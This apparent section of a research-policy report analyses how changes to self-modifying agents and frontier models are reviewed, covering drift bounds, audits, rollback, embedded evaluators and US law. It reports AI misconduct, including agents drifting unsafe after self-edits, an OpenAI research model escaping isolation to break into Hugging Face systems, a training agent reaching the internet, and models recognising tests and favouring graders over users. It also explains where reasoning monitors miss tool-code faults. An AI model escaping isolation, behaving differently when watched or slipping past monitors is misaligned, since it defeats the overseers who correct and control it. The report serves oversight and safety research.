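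In *SEABench*, Das, Viswanathan and colleagues (2026) studied subtler failures in a personal assistant with access to a fictional user's email, calendar, health records and finances. Each of 48 sequences began with five ordinary tasks, during which the assistant could rewrite its instructions, memory procedures or tools. The researchers then froze the assistant and gave it five tasks that it could complete either safely or unsafely. A copy that had never changed itself did the same tasks. In one case, an assistant built a tool that hid sensitive details only on request, when it should have hidden them by default.

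In the final tests, with three models, the self-modifying assistants behaved unsafely in 316 of 720 cases and the unchanged copies in none. That comparison is misleading on its own, because the software had rewritten the tasks to find cases where only the self-modifying assistant failed. Across all the task versions it tried, the self-modifying assistants failed in 1,105 of 3,435 attempts (32.2%) and the unchanged copies in 833 (24.3%). This difference of about 8 percentage points is more informative, although the search probably inflated it too. Self-modification also raised the share of tasks completed in the final tests from 35.7% to 47.2%.

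*Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey, concludes that nobody has yet established how common this kind of drift is. Measuring this would require an ordinary stream of proposed changes, a fixed set of safety tests, and records of which changes the system kept and which it rejected. The experiments so far are good evidence that harmless experience can make an agent less safe, but a company can't use them to predict how much its own agent will change.

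### Remedies and what they cost

For medical devices, the FDA recommends including the original version in every comparison as a fixed baseline. Doing this for the bug-fixing agent means running three versions on each task instead of two, which increases the amount of testing by half. Feng and colleagues' second simulation suggests also keeping the best later versions as baselines, which requires even more testing.

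After years of changes, the original may be too weak to be a useful standard. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) lets an operator replace the reference version, but only after a separate "bridge" test against the old one. If ε is the loss that the gate tolerates against the current reference, and ρ₁, ρ₂ and so on are the losses tolerated at each replacement, then

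total loss compared with the original ≤ ε + ρ₁ + ρ₂ + …

Suppose an agent accepts 100 edits, the company replaces the reference after every 20, and every tolerance is 1 point. Each of the four replacements can add at most 1 point of loss, and the edits since the last replacement can add 1 more, so the total loss is at most 5 points. A gate that compared each edit only with its predecessor could allow a loss of 100 points. The bridge tests need fresh data and their own share of the budget for false acceptances. The limit covers only the abilities the company measures.

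The company could cap total drift by setting a maximum total loss in advance and accepting no more edits once the tolerances add up to that maximum. Useful edits would then have to wait for a person to review the system and set a new limit.

Predicting drift from changes in the score is less reliable. *SAHOO* (2026) assumes that drift in any cycle is at most a constant times the change in quality, so total drift is at most that constant times the sum of the sizes of all the changes. The paper concludes that if quality stays about level on average, drift grows only with the square root of the number of cycles. This does not follow, because if quality alternately rises and falls by 1 point, the sizes of the changes add up to 100 points after 100 cycles, not 10. The assumption can also fail, as it would for the sushi updates, which differed in safety but had the same score. Directly measuring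 the distance from the original with a fixed set of safety tests avoids both problems.

Feng and colleagues found that no automatic policy they studied could control errors indefinitely without losing much of the benefit of good updates. They suggest having experts review the whole product every couple of years, with an automatic policy handling the updates in between. An agent that edits itself every day would need such reviews much more often.

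A review of this kind should test all the accepted edits together, allow more time per task than the routine gate does, and repeat the safety tests given to the original version. It should also cover every version in the lineage, since tampering from early rounds can survive in the final agent.

Such audits require many test runs and still miss some harmful combinations. In the AgentDojo experiment, a method that re-evaluated the entire harness used 1,200 extra test runs per update and missed 6 of the 22 harmful combinations. Auditing after every 20 edits would reduce the average to 60 runs per edit, but a harmful combination could then stay in use for up to 20 edits.

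A monitor can cover some of the time between audits. Das and colleagues trained one to read the assistant's written reasoning. It stopped 56 of 79 harmful answers and wrongly flagged 11 of 113 harmless ones. It caught about 90% of the failures caused by changes to instructions or memory, but 55% of those from changes to tools and skills, because the fault could lie in a tool's code while the reasoning looked normal.

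If an audit finds a sudden loss, the company can search its saved versions for the edit that caused it. With 20 edits since the last audit, it can find the edit in about five tests by repeatedly testing the middle version and discarding the half that can't contain the cause. This doesn't work for a gradual decline, where no single edit caused the loss. For a harmful combination, the search finds only the edit that completed it, which may be harmless alone. Removing an old edit can also break later ones that depend on it.

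Restoring an earlier version does not undo what the agent has done. *A Graph-Based Reinforcement Learning Framework for Structured Drift Diagnosis and Recovery* (2026), which deals with agents that go wrong during a single task, allows automatic rollback only if the agent has only read data since the error. If it has written anything, a person takes over. A bug-fixing agent writes code constantly, so under this rule most of its rollbacks would need a person to check the fixes it had made since the bad edit.

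Repairing the current version may preserve more of what the agent has learned, but the repairs tested so far have only partly restored safety. Shao and colleagues gave one self-trained model extra safety training, which raised its rate of safe answers from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below the level before self-training. When they told the coding agent to treat its memories as references rather than rules, its refusal rate for harmful requests rose from 54.4% to 66.9%. Deleting the memories would restore the original 99.4% refusal rate, but the agent would lose everything it had learned about fixing bugs.

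## Who reviews changes to frontier models, and what weakens that review?

The companies that build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models, now use them to help develop the next ones. If an auditor treats a whole company, including its models and training pipeline, as one system, then that system partly modifies itself. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the nonprofit evaluator METR estimates that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR would not be surprised if the true factor were nearer 1.3 or 3. METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%.

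### How developers approve changes

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, divides a model's life into three stages. The model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before the model moves to the next stage. The table draws on a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

| Stage | Where the model works | Main safeguards |
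|---|---|---|
| Research | In isolated environments | Isolation and monitoring |
| Staff use | In employees' daily work, with access to the internet, internal messages, source code and infrastructure | Alignment, classifiers that block dangerous requests, and monitoring |
| Release | With outside customers | Alignment, classifiers, and investigation of misuse afterwards |

OpenAI does not yet trust alignment (getting a model to behave as its developers intend) to prevent harm by itself, so it relies on isolation in the research stage. Frontier models are trained without internet access. Monitoring software automatically stops a job if it detects that the model has reached the internet, and a central control system can cut off a job's output within 35 seconds of an order. Before employees can use a model in their daily work, OpenAI tests whether the model tries to get around security limits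 and how easy it is to monitor. Before release, the company runs further tests and publishes the results, and outsiders test the most capable models.

A model can do damage long before anyone considers releasing it. In July 2026, an OpenAI research model got past its isolation during an internal cybersecurity test and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had no plans to release the model, so a release review would never have examined it. A review before staff started using the model would also have come too late, because it was still in the research stage.

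OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, proposes an earlier check. Developers would have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns by trial and error. Ideally this would be a safety case, an evidence-based argument of the kind that aviation and nuclear power use. OpenAI calls that standard an aspiration and is still writing the framework.

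Other rules depend on what a model can do. The 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* required the company to sufficiently reduce the risk before releasing a model with a "High" level of a dangerous capability, such as AI self-improvement. For a "Critical" level, it also required safeguards during development. OpenAI began rewriting its rules in August 2026, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

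Anthropic reports on individual models and also publishes periodic Risk Reports. The one published on 14 August 2026 covered the period to 15 July. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, it raised the estimated risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low" and disclosed an internal model that Anthropic does not plan to release. Periodic reports can cover such models, but only after a delay. The previous report dates from February, and if the next one also takes six months, a change made on 16 July could take seven months to appear in a Risk Report.

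These reports also assess AI that does AI research, and outside reviewers have disagreed with the company on this subject. In February 2026 Anthropic argued that the catastrophic risk from its models automating research was very low. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report did not adequately support that claim. In August Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, but not yet by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this statement with the private version that METR read. In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher than two. Anthropic also thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low, so the public statement was defensible, but readers could not see how close the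 estimate was to two.

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* requires a safety case before the company releases a model that has reached a critical capability level. For models that could greatly accelerate or automate AI research, it also requires one before large-scale use inside the company.

| Rule | What sets off a review | Tied to |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's safety reviews | A model moves to staff use or to release | Release, inside or outside the company |
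| OpenAI's proposed safety documentation | A frontier training run is about to continue | A change to the model |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (2025) | A model reaches a High or Critical level | Capability |
| Anthropic's Risk Reports | A reporting period ends | The calendar |
| Google DeepMind's safety cases (2025) | A model at a critical level is about to go into wide use | Capability and release |

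Only OpenAI's proposal for training runs treats the change itself as the trigger for review. Some older policies required review when many small changes added up. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* includes Anthropic's earlier rule, which called for a new assessment when a model had four times as much effective compute (computing power adjusted for better methods) or six months of accumulated fine-tuning and similar improvements.

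None of the rules in the table lists an edit to a harness as a trigger for review, so if an agent at one of these companies rewrote its own tools after the staff-use review, that edit alone would not require another. OpenAI continuously monitors all internal use of models with tools, which might catch the consequences. But this monitoring audits behaviour after the edit takes effect, so it can't replace a review that must approve the edit first.

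### What outside reviewers may see and publish

Outside evaluators used to test mostly the finished model, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier. Apollo, which studies whether models deceive their developers, adds that many risks depend on a company's procedures as much as on the model. In one example, from Anthropic's August report, classifiers meant to block help with biological weapons did not run on 133 million contractor chats from May 2025 to April 2026. Testing the model alone would not have revealed this, because the fault was in where the classifiers ran.

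Anthropic and OpenAI have since agreed to let reviewers work inside their companies. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that six METR employees had begun to receive "employee-like access". On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced assessments by four organisations, each assigned a narrower subject.

| Reviewer | Access | Publication |
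|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Internal tools and systems, at nearly the level of Anthropic's own risk team | Anthropic has no veto but can require narrow redactions |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records, and approved employees | Two reports; OpenAI can ask for redactions of confidential information |
| METR at OpenAI | Saved versions of the model, training runs and monitoring records from OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | Independent, subject to redactions and possible delays |
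| Transluce at OpenAI | A handful of models with their written reasoning, selected alignment tests and safety-case documents | Results on released models only, subject to redactions |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internal activity of models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some findings made public |

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised employee-like access in September, but Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that the pilot falls short of this. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four organisations seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. Employees can point out what an auditor has failed to ask about. OpenAI replied that no standards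 exist yet for this kind of evaluation, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to people not on the approved list.

The terms on publishing employees' statements also limit the review. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's account of them. Apollo can publish something an employee told it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. OpenAI can't ask for a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable.

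Independence also depends on money and on who controls access. Under Anthropic's criteria, evaluators should hold no shares in the company they evaluate. METR took no payment from Anthropic for its assessment of AI acceleration, and Transluce is taking none from OpenAI, though Anthropic and OpenAI both supply computing. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's work looks more like contract work for OpenAI, since its main audience is OpenAI's researchers. Anthropic's other evaluators, SecureBio and Accenture, have less access than METR and narrower rights to publish.

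A company can limit an evaluator's access even when the evaluator is unpaid. OpenAI, for example, approves the Transluce employees who take part and decides whether they may see more than the agreement provides. Transluce has some protection because it will publish which requests OpenAI declined and can take disputes to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee will also receive the unredacted report, so it can check whether the public version is fair, but outsiders have to rely on the committee for that check.

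Anthropic had no veto over the main conclusions about risk in METR's acceleration report, but it redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers move faster. METR could disclose that the redactions mattered, and it listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss, much as Zhao's auditor must name a missing record. Readers therefore know where the gaps are but can't check the reasoning that relied on the redacted evidence.

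An evaluator can also preserve the record of what a company first claimed. After receiving METR's comments on the February Risk Report, Anthropic prepared changes to it. METR (2026) published reviews of both versions and advised readers to use its review of the original, because that one assessed the report as Anthropic first wrote it. Without that review, the public might have seen only the corrected argument and concluded that Anthropic's own process had produced it.

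A good review requires more than access. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, stresses evaluators' expertise and tests that others can repeat, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Tests that rely on the most privileged access are the hardest to repeat, because other researchers cannot obtain the same models or data.

### When models recognise tests

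A before-and-after test relies on the model behaving in the test as it would in use. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases.

Suppose an auditor runs 500 tests on such a model and sees no misconduct. If the results represented ordinary use, the auditor could conclude with 95% confidence that the true rate of misconduct in such situations was below 0.6%. But in 480 of the 500 tests, the model would have considered that it was being tested. If the auditor trusts only the other 20, the upper limit rises to about 14%. Those 20 may also be unusual cases, and a model may recognise a test without saying so in writing.

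Despite the 96% figure, the model may behave well whether or not it thinks it is being tested. But the auditor needs evidence of that, and there is reason to doubt it for models in general. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) recounts earlier joint work in which Apollo and OpenAI found that awareness of evaluation and oversight affects how models behave. They also found that, as reinforcement learning goes on, models can increasingly favour what a grader prefers over what users ask for. A self-modifying system that learns from its gate's decisions is under similar pressure.

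One way to make tests harder for models to recognize is to make them more realistic. OpenAI replays records of employees' real work with Codex, its coding agent, to measure how a new model tends to behave. These tests contain real files and requests, so they lack many of the artificial details that give a test away. But once the new model acts differently from the old one, the recorded results of the old model's actions no longer fit, and someone has to simulate what would have happened next.

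Auditors can also study real use. One claim Apollo will assess is that models have not attempted to subvert oversight while OpenAI's employees were using them. This evidence doesn't depend on a model mistaking a test for real work. But auditors may learn little from it about rare situations, because an agent that fixes ordinary bugs for a month may never have an opportunity to do serious harm.

Auditors can also inspect a model's internals. In the system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025), Anthropic reported that it had found and suppressed internal features linked to recognising tests. The model then misbehaved somewhat more often in some tests. An auditor could run the same experiment on the old and new versions after each round of training. The result would depend on having found the right features, and suppressing them may also disturb other behaviour, so the auditor would need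 to investigate a rise in misconduct further before attributing it to the latest change.

### When changes outnumber reviewers

METR's assessment at Anthropic took about two and a half full-time staff eleven weeks on a single question. Apollo is assigning six people to OpenAI for four months. Reviews on this scale are practical for a new generation of models, but nobody could repeat them for every training run, let alone every edit to a harness.

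AI agents working on a single project can already take more actions than people can read. OpenAI used 10,000 agents together on the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow. If each agent took one action a minute, they would take 600,000 an hour. A person who checked one action every ten seconds would check 360 an hour, so keeping up would take nearly 1,700 people.

In an incident at OpenAI on 20 September, a training agent gained limited internet access. Monitoring software detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began to review the alert three minutes later, but OpenAI did not stop the job for another two and a half hours. The central control system now needs only 35 seconds to carry out a stop order, but most of the delay came after the alert, when someone had to work out what had happened and decide what to do. Automatic stopping shortens this delay but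 interrupts some harmless jobs.

Commercial pressure makes the problem worse. A LessWrong discussion of Kwa's essay on how much AI speeds up Anthropic's researchers describes a limit on that speedup. If half of the work isn't coding and can't be sped up, even instant coding can only double total output. Review is part of the half that isn't coding, so a company that wants to more than double its output has a reason to shorten reviews, skip some, or hand them to AI.

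Developers can also make changes more slowly. OpenAI paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks in the summer of 2026 and held back its largest planned run. After the September incident, it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October, while it found the cause and added two independent layers of blocking. A pause gives reviewers time to catch up, but a company that pauses alone may fall behind its competitors. OpenAI has therefore proposed thresholds at which every developer would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before going further (*OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI*, 2026). The proposal doesn't specify the thresholds or how to pass them.

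OpenAI suggests using a model's perplexity on text as one way to tell when it has reached a threshold. Perplexity would track changes to the weights but not to the harness. The edits in *Self-Harness*, for example, improved the agent but left the model's perplexity unchanged. OpenAI would combine perplexity with other tests, which would have to run the model in its best current harness to catch such improvements.

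The remaining option is to have AI do more of the reviewing. OpenAI already uses software to monitor every frontier model during research and staff use. Its strongest models also try to break out of its training environments to test how well they are isolated, and an automatic reviewer sends risky coding actions back to the employee who requested them. These tools can review far more than people can, but they may fail on the same cases as the models they check, particularly if both were trained on the same data.

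A second AI auditor adds little if it has the same blind spots as the first. Suppose two auditors each miss 20 of 100 harmful changes. If their errors are independent, only about 4 changes will get past both. If the second auditor also misses 15 of the 20 changes that the first one misses, 15 will get past both. The auditors' agreement on the changes they flag would not reveal this overlap. To measure it, someone has to plant known harmful changes and count how many both auditors miss.

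METR has stress-tested OpenAI's monitors, and the two organisations have preliminarily agreed on another such assessment. Using auditors from different developers may reduce how often they miss the same problems, and a similar stress test could measure by how much. In Wang, Zhang and Shao's experiments, the best auditors from Anthropic and OpenAI found similar shares of the planted tampering, but those totals do not show whether they missed the same edits.

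People can check the rest by sampling. If reviewers examine 300 randomly chosen changes that the AI auditors approved and find nothing harmful, they can conclude with 95% confidence that fewer than about 1% of the approved changes are harmful. This estimate depends on the reviewers' ability to recognise harm, and almost 1,000 of 100,000 approved changes could still be harmful. A company would therefore need people to review in full the changes with the worst possible consequences.

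### What US law requires

Anthropic and OpenAI's main operating company are incorporated in Delaware, whose courts require directors to make a good-faith effort to monitor a company's main risks. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court let a shareholder sue the directors of an ice-cream maker after contaminated products killed three people, because the complaint supported an inference that the board had no system for overseeing food safety. By analogy, a frontier developer's board would be exposed to similar suits if it received no reports on the safety of its models. The duty is a weak check on particular changes, since directors who have a working oversight system but make a poor decision will usually not be liable. Both companies are also public benefit corporations, whose directors must weigh the public's interests as well as the shareholders', but generally only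 shareholders can sue to enforce this duty.

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, report critical safety incidents to the state, and send the state regular summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models. Violations can cost up to $1 million each. A developer must also publish a report on each new frontier model, or "substantially modified" version of one, before or at release.

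That last rule depends partly on whether a model has been modified, but the developer's own framework explains how it decides when a modification is substantial. The law defines a frontier model by the computing power used in training, including later fine-tuning. An edit to a harness uses almost none, so it probably does not count. SB 53 requires developers to disclose how far they used outside evaluators but does not require them to use any. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) observe in *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* that new laws increasingly rely on companies' own frameworks to hold them accountable. The content of those frameworks therefore matters as much as the statute. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to show how the company meets the Californian and European rules, is separate from its Preparedness Framework and can define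 catastrophic risk differently.

Congress has passed nothing comparable. *The strongest AI bills yet*, published by the news outlet Transformer in December 2026, describes three major proposals. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations, let the government block dangerous models, and leave stronger state laws in place.

| Proposal | Distinctive provisions |
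|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Approval before a developer releases an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside AI companies, liability for models' unintended actions against third parties, and a power to require limits on how fast capabilities grow |

The MONITOR Act's approval requirement applies to release, so it would not have covered the OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face. The SAFE AI Act comes closer to overseeing changes as they happen. Its evaluators would have a legal position that METR and Transluce lack, and its limit on growth could keep changes from happening faster than evaluators can review them. Most of its measures would not start for 18 months.

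A limit on growth would also need an agreed way to measure it. METR's main estimate was that Anthropic's scores on a combined index of benchmarks had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before, but other reasonable choices in the analysis gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. If the law capped growth at 1.5 times the earlier rate, the same company could be within the limit or well over it, depending on the method. The regulator would therefore have to choose the method before the developer reported its results.
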